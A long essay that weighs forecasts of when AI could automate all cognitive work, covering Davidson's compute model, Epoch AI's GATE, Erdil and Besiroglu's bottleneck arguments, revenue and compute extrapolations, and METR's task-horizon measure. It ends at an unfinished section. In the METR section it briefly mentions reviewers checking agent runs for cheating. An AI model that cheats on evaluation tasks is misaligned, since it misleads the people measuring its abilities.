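Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, mainly estimated how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it, but the same calculation also gave a date for AGI. The report counts a task as automated when companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year if they made this a priority, and there are enough chips to run all the copies required. The AGI date is therefore when AI could do all cognitive work, whether or not anyone uses it to do so.

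His starting point is Cotra's range of training requirements, each raised tenfold because automating all cognitive work is a higher bar than transformative AI. His best guess is 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. He then guesses that AI able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, needs 10,000 times less, or 10^32. The model, which Epoch AI programmed, repeats four steps:

1. Multiply the money spent on the largest training run by the computation a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. This gives the effective compute of that run.
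2. Look up what share of tasks AI can do at that level.
3. Add the AI's work to that of people in three places: the general economy, chip research and software research.
4. Work out how much the economy, chips and algorithms have improved, and start again.

Steps 3 and 4 add what Cotra left out. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can then do twice as much of the other half, so output doubles if AI keeps pace. AI could also do far more of its own half than people did, but the tasks left to people would limit the benefit. Under Davidson's guess about that limit, output could rise at most eightfold. More generally, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. At 20% automation, output rises by between 25% and 95%. Research speeds up in the same way.

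Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its value. Spending on AI chips then doubles roughly every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling. Research budgets also grow faster.

### One run, and then ten thousand

The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That left seven and a half orders of magnitude to reach 20% automation and another four to reach 100%.

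With every input at its best-guess value, full automation becomes possible in 2044. The first seven and a half orders of magnitude take most of two decades, and the last four take about five years, which puts the 20% mark in about 2039. The last four go so quickly because AI does a growing share of the research. Davidson found that they would take about 12 years with human effort alone.

To estimate the uncertainty, he ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he found plausible. The median date for full automation was 2043. A tenth of the runs reached it before 2030 and a fifth by late 2032, while at least a tenth had not reached it by 2100.

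Cotra's original model gave 2053 rather than 2043, with almost the same training requirements. Davidson estimates that AI's contribution to research and growth explains about six years of the difference, and faster growth in spending explains about two. Because the 2043 date is a revision of Cotra's forecast, it isn't independent support for that forecast.

### The inputs that move the date most

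The training requirement matters most. The table shows three runs of each model.

| Training requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap between 20% and 100% automation | Cotra's model: transformative AI | Davidson's model: full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 1,000x | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 10,000x | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 1,000,000x | 2062 | 2050 |

Multiplying the requirement by a million delays the date by 19 years in Cotra's model and by 12 in Davidson's. The delay is shorter in Davidson's model because, even if full automation is very hard, AI passes the easier thresholds first and then helps with the rest. Davidson also repeated the 10,000 runs with a typical requirement of 10^31, which some readers considered more realistic, and the median fell to 2034.

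He kept Cotra's cautious rate of algorithmic progress and estimated that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years.

The date also depends on how far longer thinking (test-time compute) can replace training. A smaller model can match a larger one by generating many answers and picking the best. By the time anyone could afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, there would be enough chips to run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI, so companies would have plenty of computation for this. Including the effect moves the best-guess date about five years earlier. In 2023 this was a side calculation based on a few experiments, but the use of test-time compute has since spread, which is a good reason to include it.

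If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between 20% and 100% automation makes full automation arrive earlier, because useful AI appears earlier and starts speeding up research sooner. Readers can test this on the website that accompanies Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Guesses inside the model

Nobody has measured the size of that gap. Davidson compared GPT-3 with GPT-2, which had a training run 300 times smaller, and guessed that two more steps of that size might be enough. That suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. He also noted that people with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher. By what he called a heroic extrapolation, a tenfold increase in brain size would add about 120 points, which suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude. He settled on four as a compromise, within a range from one to eight.

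Other inputs are at least as uncertain. He estimated that unlimited AGI would raise world output about sixfold if no machines or buildings were added, and he called this a wild guess. Drawing such inputs at random from his ranges 10,000 times shows how much the date varies, but it doesn't test whether the ranges are right.

More fundamentally, Davidson assumes that researchers in 2020 could have trained AGI with the ideas they had, given an enormous computer and two to five years to experiment with it, and that every later discovery only reduces the computation required. Like Cotra's model, his therefore cannot represent the paradigm shifts that Yudkowsky expected. It also leaves out training data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise, which may not grow as fast as computing power. Davidson lists these omissions, along with delays in putting AI to use.

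### What recent data do to the 2043 date

His growth assumptions are easier to check. He expected the effective compute of the largest run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year once investors recognised AI's potential, and then by about 0.4. The measured rate is 10.7x a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude. If that rate has held since 2020, effective compute reached about 5 × 10^29 by 2026. It would pass his 20% threshold in about 2028 and his threshold for full automation in about 2032, even without any acceleration from AI. This is why John Crox got a median of 2030 when he put newer growth figures into the model. The model's earlier result of 2043 relies on inputs that are now out of date.

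The threshold for 2028 is a good test of the model. AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy if companies used it wherever it was profitable. If effective compute passes 10^32 and AI is worth only a small fraction of that amount, the model's requirements are too low.

Davidson's model also reports how fast software and world output typically grow in the years before full automation, so current growth rates can be used to estimate how far away it is. The two measures give contradictory estimates. Algorithms that become three times as efficient every year double in efficiency about every seven and a half months. In the model's median results, software improves that quickly only in the last two years before full automation. But world output should be growing at almost 9% a year five years before full automation and at a little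 over 3% ten years before. Its actual growth of about 3% suggests that full automation is at least a decade away.

Neither reading is very reliable. The software figure mostly shows that he set the normal pace of progress too low. The output figure leaves out the time companies need to adopt AI, which is why he warned that its growth rates were too high. But because the two conflict, no single set of his inputs fits both the fast progress of AI systems and the ordinary growth of the economy.

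### GATE and the choice to invest

The "wake-up" is one of the cruder parts of the 2023 model. Davidson chose both when investors change their minds and how fast investment grows afterward, without considering whether the investments would be profitable. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, instead calculates investment within the model. It combines a compute-based model of AI development and automation with a model of economic growth in which people weigh spending today against the later returns from automation. Expanding investment quickly is costly, which prevents sudden jumps. More investment buys more computation, which automates more tasks and raises output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI.

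Epoch AI's model yields very fast growth once a moderate share of tasks is automated, long before full automation. The human labour force grows slowly because people take decades to raise, whereas the AI workforce can grow as fast as chips are built to run it. Epoch AI expected this to produce explosive growth but was surprised by how soon it began and how little it depended on the model's exact settings.

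With the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The figure astonished the hosts. At that rate, the world economy would double in a little over three years. To reach 23%, the growth rate would have to rise more than sevenfold between 2026 and 2027.

With the same settings, the model directs 20% of world output to AI immediately, or about $20 trillion a year. Actual investment in 2025 and 2026 was far lower. Epoch AI calls this prediction unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when much of the work would require robots and other equipment. The model also holds technology outside AI constant, which pushes its results in the opposite direction. It ignores regulation and public resistance, and it handles the period around full automation badly.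 Training has value in the model only because it extends automation to more tasks, so spending on training falls to zero once AI can do them all.

For these reasons, GATE is a tool for comparing scenarios, and its default run should not be treated as a forecast comparable to the survey date of 2047. The default run has not matched events so far, but that does not refute the feedback loop. Either investors have been less confident of the returns than the model assumes, or they could not have spent so much so fast. Either explanation is a reason to expect later dates than a model with perfectly informed investors would give.

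A year after the release, Epoch AI described GATE as having more than forty parameters and simulations that could be unstable. Users can get almost any date by adjusting that many inputs, so a match with one year's events would not prove much. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential models of this kind as thoroughly as they test climate and economic models. These testers would be independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict, and would challenge the models' main assumptions and compare their predictions with what happens. Few of the modellers are independent of one another either. Cotra and Davidson worked for the same funder, and Epoch AI both programmed Davidson's model and built GATE.

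## The argument from bottlenecks, and the replies to it

In GATE, explosive growth begins once AI can do a moderate share of tasks, and the default run puts that within a couple of years. Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI, and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded it, also expect explosive growth, but they think the automation that would trigger it is decades away. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. Besiroglu largely agrees. The two explained their view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025, just after founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and whose investors include Patel.

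Patel introduced both men as forecasting 2045 or later, but only Erdil named that year. He said "around 2045" for an AI that can do everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu called himself a little more bullish and suggested shortening Erdil's forecast by five years or 20%, which gives 2040 or 2041.

In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Erdil estimated that 99% of remote jobs would be automated in 40 years. Cotra said 13 years and Kokotajlo four. Erdil later cut his estimate to 30 years, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. By April 2025 he had cut it to 20, which put the date at 2045, about 18 years earlier than he had forecast a year and a half before. AI's progress in mathematics and its sales growth had sped up, but he did not shorten his forecast further because its ability to act independently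 and stay coherent over long tasks had improved only at the pace he expected.

Neither man seems to have published a new date since, so 2045 is Erdil's estimate from before the AI agents of late 2025 and 2026 existed. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasts and lists theirs last. Everyone in it who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

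### Which trend to extend

People who expect full automation within a few years often point to how far AI has come in the last five. Erdil asks which measured trend they are extending. No benchmark tracks how much remote work AI could take over. Extending the trend in the share of American income that goes to workers would put automation a century or more away. Most people rely on their sense of how impressive the systems are, but nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do whole jobs.

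Besiroglu gave Patel a rough count. Over about ten years, the computing power used for the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI gained roughly three big abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning about mathematics and code. That is about one ability for every three orders of magnitude. He thought developers could add three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output, so at the same rate they could expect about one more big ability. He said at least three were still missing: coherence over very long tasks, independent action, and a human-like grasp of images, sound and text together.

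Epoch AI has measured training compute growing 3.6x a year, a rate that would use up those three or four orders of magnitude between about 2030 and 2032. The count is uncertain, because three events are too few to establish a rate and another person might divide AI's progress into six abilities or two. But it explains how someone can accept that progress has been fast and still expect automation in the 2040s.

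Events over the following year weakened this argument. In late 2025 programmers found that AI agents could carry out long software projects largely on their own. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that many people had said this would require AI that keeps learning on the job, or some other major change of design. As far as he can tell, none of those changes came. Developers used more data and computing power, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step. At least in software, part of what Besiroglu counted as missing arrived within months of his interview.

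### Erdil's revenue extrapolation, rerun

Erdil considers revenue the most reliable trend available, and he uses the revenue of NVIDIA, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to both AI companies and large technology firms. His target is what the world pays for remote work. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

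If NVIDIA's revenue kept doubling at the same pace, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter. If that continued, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, because the percentage growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. Erdil thinks both extrapolations are unrealistic and assumes something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% per doubling. He points to the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice more since 2000.

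Under a 30% fall, each doubling takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes T years, then n doublings take:

T × (1.43^n − 1) ÷ 0.43 years

The world spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's chips in 2024, and reaching $20 trillion would take 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year with no slowdown, that would take 7.6 years, which matches Erdil's figure. With his slowdown it would take 33 years, well past his own median. If the growth rate fell by 22% with each doubling, it would take 20 years. If it fell by 10%, it would take only 11, so his claim that any slowdown at all leads to a multi-decade forecast is too strong.

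The same rule can start from the AI companies' own sales in 2026. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) both rely on unnamed sources. Their figures add up to about $135 billion a year, which would have to double 7.2 times to reach $20 trillion.

| Starting revenue | First doubling | Target reached with no slowdown | Target reached if growth falls 30% per doubling |
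|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2024: $100 billion | 12 months | 2032 | 2058 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026: $135 billion | 6 months | 2030 | 2040 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026: $135 billion | 4 months | 2029 | 2036 |

Erdil's rule and target now give dates between 2036 and 2040. Nearly all of the change comes from faster growth. If the $135 billion took a full year to double, the rule would still give about 2055.

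The main question is therefore which first doubling time to use, and the evidence supports the range in the table. Wiblin puts the two companies' combined growth over the six months before July 2026 at 700% a year, which is a doubling every four months. Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Over five and a half months, its revenue had grown at a rate of 85-fold a year, or more than six doublings. From $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, the rate was between four- and sevenfold a year, or two to three doublings. Growth is still very fast, but this is the kind of slowdown that Erdil predicted.

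The target is at least as uncertain as the growth rate. Mechanize's website, as quoted by Fortune, puts the world's total wages, for both physical and remote work, at around $60 trillion a year. With that target, the two 2026 rows give 2044 and 2052, so the rule can still put the automation of all labour in the 2040s. The target could also be lower. If AI did remote work for a tenth of the wage and competition pushed its price down to match, AI companies could automate all remote work on $2 trillion of revenue, which the rule reaches by about 2030. But customers might buy more work at the lower price, which would push revenue back up.

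A commenter on the forum user Sharmake's repost of the essay made the more basic objection that NVIDIA's revenue measures what companies put into AI and is a poor measure of how much work they get out of it. Using the AI companies' own sales largely answers this objection, because their customers are paying for results. However, sales still don't show what fraction of a job AI can do, since people also pay trillions of dollars for oil, as Erdil himself remarked to Patel.

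Besiroglu told Patel that $100 billion of revenue at OpenAI would not change his view much, but that $500 billion would change it "quite a lot". Starting from $70 billion, with a first doubling in six months and Erdil's slowdown after that, OpenAI's revenue would reach $500 billion in about two years. By the end of 2028 it should be fairly clear whether Besiroglu has to revise his date by the standard he gave Patel.

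### How much computing power the work would take

Erdil has a second calculation that also gives about 20 years. He expects AI at first to be no more efficient than the human brain at turning computation into useful work. Full automation would then need roughly as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, all of humanity comes to about 10^25. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, spending $10 trillion a year would bring the total to 10^26 in about 2045, ten times the human figure.

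The stock of chips has grown faster than this calculation requires. Wiblin says that the world's available AI computing power is tripling every year. At that rate, starting from the end of 2024, it would reach 10^25 in early 2032 and 10^26 in 2034. If growth instead slowed to 1.5x a year after 2029, it would reach those levels in late 2035 and 2041. Erdil's year is right only if growth slows more sharply than that or if AI needs more computation than he assumed. Both are possible, and published estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of a million.

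Erdil supported his view of AI's efficiency with the industry's revenue per chip. In early 2025 the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each equivalent of an H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2022. This was close to world output per person and had not risen since the release of ChatGPT, even though the models had become far more capable. All the growth in sales had come from adding chips. He saw no reason to expect revenue per chip to rise dramatically until AI had automated the economy, and would not have been surprised if it fell.

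The value of a unit of computing power seems to have risen in 2026. The two companies' revenue was growing eightfold a year while the world's AI computing power tripled. If their own stock of chips grew in line with the world's, they were earning about 60% more per unit of computing power after six months. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an H100 also rose, by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although the chip was four years old and much better ones were on sale.

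He also cites an analysis of METR's software tasks by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. As AI has become able to do longer tasks, its cost has stayed at about 3% of what a person would charge. Erdil had expected this advantage to shrink as AI took on longer and more independent work. But AI does best at software, so Erdil's expectation could still prove right for other jobs.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

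Most forecasts of full automation within a few years rely on a software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research enough to drive further progress without matching growth in hardware. Erdil considers such a loop unlikely. He estimated about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade from 2025, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

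His first reason is that research is a messy job like any other. Writing code and interpreting results are only parts of it, so he doesn't expect AI to automate research much sooner than remote work in general. The second is that research needs experiments, which require chips and data. If a company multiplied its thinking power a thousandfold but kept the same chips, waiting for experiments would soon limit its progress. He adds that many of the best improvements to algorithms only work in very large models, so nobody can discover them on small computers. He describes these arguments as "not very strong" and thinks the loop would be about as likely as not if they failed.

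Besiroglu gave Patel some evidence that hardware is important. Traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly in line with computer chips. AI algorithms improved at the same pace until developers began to scale up computing power in the 2010s, and then the two accelerated together. New methods tend to come from the companies with the most chips, and several of the most important, including the transformer design behind today's language models, were ways of using hardware better. He and his colleagues have also used economists' work on research productivity to estimate how much faster software improves when more effort goes into it. Their estimates leave it unclear whether a feedback loop would make progress accelerate or only produce exponential growth, even if thinking were the only input that mattered.

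Patel objected that none of this shows that hardware causes the progress. OpenAI once overtook Google DeepMind with far fewer chips. He also described an informal survey by Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, on the same computers, has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of its thinking. If it makes a third of the normal progress in each of those hours, it still does ten times as much research in a year.

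Erdil answered that such estimates come from individuals, who benefit from discoveries others made with plenty of chips. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has a thirtieth of the computing power. This is a fair criticism of the survey, but the same lack of data makes his own view hard to support. Besiroglu conceded that the evidence on how well thinking can replace computing power is "really just quite poor".

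Another reply is that progress would surely suffer if the people who research AI thought fifty times more slowly. Anyone who believes in bottlenecks then has to explain why today's balance of people and chips happens to be one where slower thinking would hurt a lot and faster thinking would help only a little. A company could also pay extra to run its AI at ten times the usual speed and use it for research first, long before it had enough chips to take over every remote job. Erdil's calculation about brains instead assumes AI that works at about human speed across the whole economy. A few thousand very fast and very able AI researchers would need only a small share of the world's chips. This is the best argument against his date, although it depends on AI learning to do research long before it can do most other work.

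There is now some direct evidence. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. Progress at Anthropic is consistent with the loop not yet being self-sustaining. On the company's own index of AI abilities, its Mythos model delivered about six months' worth of improvement in three months. Anthropic's staff then used Mythos in their research, and over the next two months progress returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin thinks the jump came from the model's unusual size, but warns that two readings two months apart can't settle the matter.

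Wiblin also argues that automating research may speed up AI progress less than the faster work would suggest. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks to shared code and better tools. Yet AI has not advanced hundreds of times faster. The remaining problems got harder, and much of the extra productivity went into keeping up the old pace. If Anthropic replaced its whole staff with AI, he thinks research might go only twice as fast, or 20 times as fast.

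Forecasts of when AI could take over research have moved much more than estimates of what would follow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) nearly doubles the estimated chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Wiblin finds full automation plausible in 2028 if current trends continue. If it does happen that soon, Erdil's first reason fails and his case depends on the shortage of chips for experiments.

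### Everyday competence

Erdil and Besiroglu expect the last parts of remote work to be the hardest to automate because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Besiroglu told Patel that evolution explains the paradox. Evolution has hardly adapted the human brain to chess and algebra because they are so recent, so machines can overtake people at them quickly. Moving about, noticing what matters and pursuing a goal over a long time are skills that evolution has been refining in animals for hundreds of millions of years.

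On this view, machines' advantage over people shrinks as the work gets closer to what brains evolved to do. Erdil estimates that in early 2025 computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at independent research on the web. Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get out of a particular cave in Pokémon Red, but it was stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game.

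Part of this case is now out of date. Erdil told Patel that no reasoning model had produced even a small, interesting link between two fields of mathematics, despite having more knowledge than any mathematician. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. Wiblin says the model used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known.

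The claim about ordinary work has held up better. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined tasks from 44 professions, AI graders now prefer the human's answer to that of the best model less than 5% of the time. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that even a benchmark built as carefully as this one is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do people's jobs. When AI has to run something, the results are very different. Wiblin collected several such trials:

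- In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models turn $500 into about $10,000. The designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000.
- An AI manager of a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish officials, but also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.
- An AI-run shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent.
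- On a test that simulates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, the best model met every requirement of a task about 3% of the time.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) likewise mentions findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. None of these trials is large, and many cafés run by people also lose money. Still, the trials show that good results on well-defined tasks are weak evidence that AI can do a whole job.

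A forecast depends more on how fast AI is improving at messy work than on how well it does that work now, and nobody has measured the rate of improvement well. Wiblin says that AI agents have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure", and that no existing test can show whether the gap between their performance on messy and well-defined work is closing. AI companies train their models mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. If that training also improves judgement in other kinds of work, AI might do most remote jobs within a few years. If it does not, AI in the late 2030s could write software better than any person and still be a mediocre manager.

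### Chips, power and money

A forecaster who rejects Erdil's reasoning can still reach a late date, because computing power cannot keep growing at its present rate. So far, chips have been diverted to AI from phones, games and ordinary computers. By 2030, according to Wiblin, AI will be using so much of the world's output of chips and memory that little will be left to divert. After that, the supply of computing power for AI can grow only as fast as the factories do, and the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is rising by only about 20% a year.

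Money sets a similar limit. The largest technology companies are investing about $600 billion in AI in 2026. If that doubled every year, it would pass $9 trillion in 2030, nearly a tenth of today's world output. Wiblin estimates that, to earn a good return, the data centres built in 2026 will need to bring in about as much revenue each year as they cost to build. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, which is still well short of the amount needed, though the gap no longer looks hopeless. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power.

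Limits like these concentrate much of the probability of AGI in the years before growth slows and spread the rest over several decades, as in Cotra's 2022 forecast. One commenter on Sharmake's repost, for example, expects the rapid growth in computing power to end between 2027 and 2033, and his probability of AGI arriving soon would fall considerably if it had not arrived by then. This reasoning leads to a median in the 2040s only for someone who thinks the current boom will probably not produce AGI.

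### The need for new methods

The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, organised by the main American association of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports the bottleneck view, but the question didn't ask for a date, and someone who thinks a new method is necessary might expect one next year or in 2060. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, since training models to reason step by step was new in 2024 and standard a year later.

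To make the case for new methods, Besiroglu gave Patel the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 taught itself chess and Go to a superhuman level without human examples. It did not lead to anything close to ChatGPT, and researchers had to train AI in a different way, even though people could have called AlphaZero a small general intelligence that only needed some text to learn from.

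Patel thought language models were different, because adding reasoning to them had taken only about 1% more computation. Besiroglu replied that this step looks easy only in hindsight, because in 2015 it would have required trillions of words of training data, tens of thousands of chips and years of work on making models run faster. He expected that getting models to act independently would also take years of similar preparation and look just as simple afterwards. The agents of late 2025 came sooner than his reply suggests, at least for software.

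### Deliberate slowing

Governments or companies could also choose to delay AGI. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all said they want the world to be able to coordinate a pause if one becomes necessary. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the frontier*, that calls for an international effort to develop the tools for managing the speed of AI development. In 2023 Wiblin declined to sign a well-known call for a pause, but he now thinks the benefits of slowing down are about to outweigh the drawbacks.

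Most of these proposals would create the ability to slow down, without specifying when or for how long to use it. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, delaying it into the 2040s would require at least eight years of restraint by every company and country able to build it. A shorter pause might delay AGI by less than the length of the pause. For example, if a two-year pause stopped the training of new models but chip production continued, and the stock of chips kept tripling each year, developers would resume with nine times as much computing power as when they stopped.

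Erdil does not base his date on regulation. He told Patel that people overestimate how well governments can hold back a technology because they think of housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where the economic gains at stake were much smaller. A forecaster who accepts the revised growth figures but still expects AGI in the 2040s because of political restraint has to disagree with him on this point.

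## What AI companies say, and the trends they extrapolate

Apart from the two founders of Mechanize, hardly anyone who runs an AI company now names a date between 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI. The heads of the largest laboratories expect it around 2030 or sooner. They rely mainly on two trends: AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, and they are doing a growing share of AI research. Researchers have measured both trends, but using either to date human-level AI requires further assumptions.

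### The dates and the events

In January 2025 Dario Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman told Bloomberg the same year that AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* lists these statements alongside two by Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. In late 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 and was "100%" sure it would exceed the intelligence of all people combined by 2030. Demis Hassabis has usually given a date of about 2030.

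These men are not all predicting the same event. Amodei's wording allows for some people and tasks that AI does not match, so it sets a lower bar than HLMI. Musk's second date is for something far beyond HLMI. Altman used the term AGI, which has no agreed definition.

OpenAI's latest target is narrower and covers a single occupation. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can advance deep learning under human supervision. OpenAI does not give a probability of meeting this target.

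Long before ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff voted every year, mostly for fun, on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely, but half of them bet on a date within 15 years, according to Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*. Their median was therefore about 2035, when Cotra's median was about 2050 and the Metaculus median was about 2070.

### Company figures who leave room for the 2040s

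In November 2025, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, when a system would learn as well as a human and then become superhuman. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, which means between 2030 and 2045, and named no year as the most likely. He expects other companies' approach to stall, although it might still bring them huge revenues. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thinks an age of scaling lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research is now beginning.

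A forum post, *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, objects that Sutskever gave no evidence for these numbers and sometimes admitted that nobody knows how to build such a system. The objection is fair, though the wide range at least reflects how little he claims to know.

In an interview for BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*, Richard Sutton put the chance that someone will create human-like intelligence at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. At the time of the interview, he was also a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a company run by the programmer John Carmack.

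Sutton's main reason is that computing gets cheaper every year. He had already given the same odds for 2030 in Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'*, published before DeepMind's Edmonton office closed in 2023. His odds therefore seem not to have changed despite about two years of rapid progress in language models. This fits his view that language models are not the route to full intelligence. He has since co-founded another company, Oak Lab. In a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, because they stop learning once their training ends.

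Sutton's case also shows why a company's target is a poor guide to what its staff expect. When he joined Keen, Amii announced that he and Carmack were focused on developing a "genuine AI prototype" by 2030. Sutton gave only a one-in-four chance of a finished human-like mind by that year, though a prototype is a lesser goal.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Sarma and colleagues report his remark that the distribution has a long tail, so it could take much longer. His central guess is about 2034 at the latest, and only the tail reaches the 2040s.

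| Who | When | Event | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | reported 2020 | AGI | half said by about 2035 | Hao |
| LeCun, Meta | 2024 | Human-level AI | several years to a decade, with a long tail | Sarma and colleagues |
| Musk, xAI | late 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | end of 2025 | Gizmodo |
| Musk, xAI | late 2024 | AI smarter than all people combined | 2030 | Gizmodo |
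| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Gizmodo |
| Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | AGI | probably before January 2029 | Gizmodo |
| Sutton, Keen Technologies | 2025 | Human-like intelligence | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | BetaKit |
| Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a human, then becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 | Patel |
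| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 | OpenAI |

The three people whose forecasts allow for human-level AI in the 2040s all doubt that larger language models will be enough to reach it. The leaders who forecast the earliest dates run companies that build such models.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

To support an early date, people most often cite the trend in METR's time horizon. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because a high score on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence of what work an AI can do.

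METR's suite contains more than a hundred self-contained tasks with results that a computer can score. METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who complete it successfully. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

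Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for any length of task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task in human working time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon therefore measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

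A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon is growing

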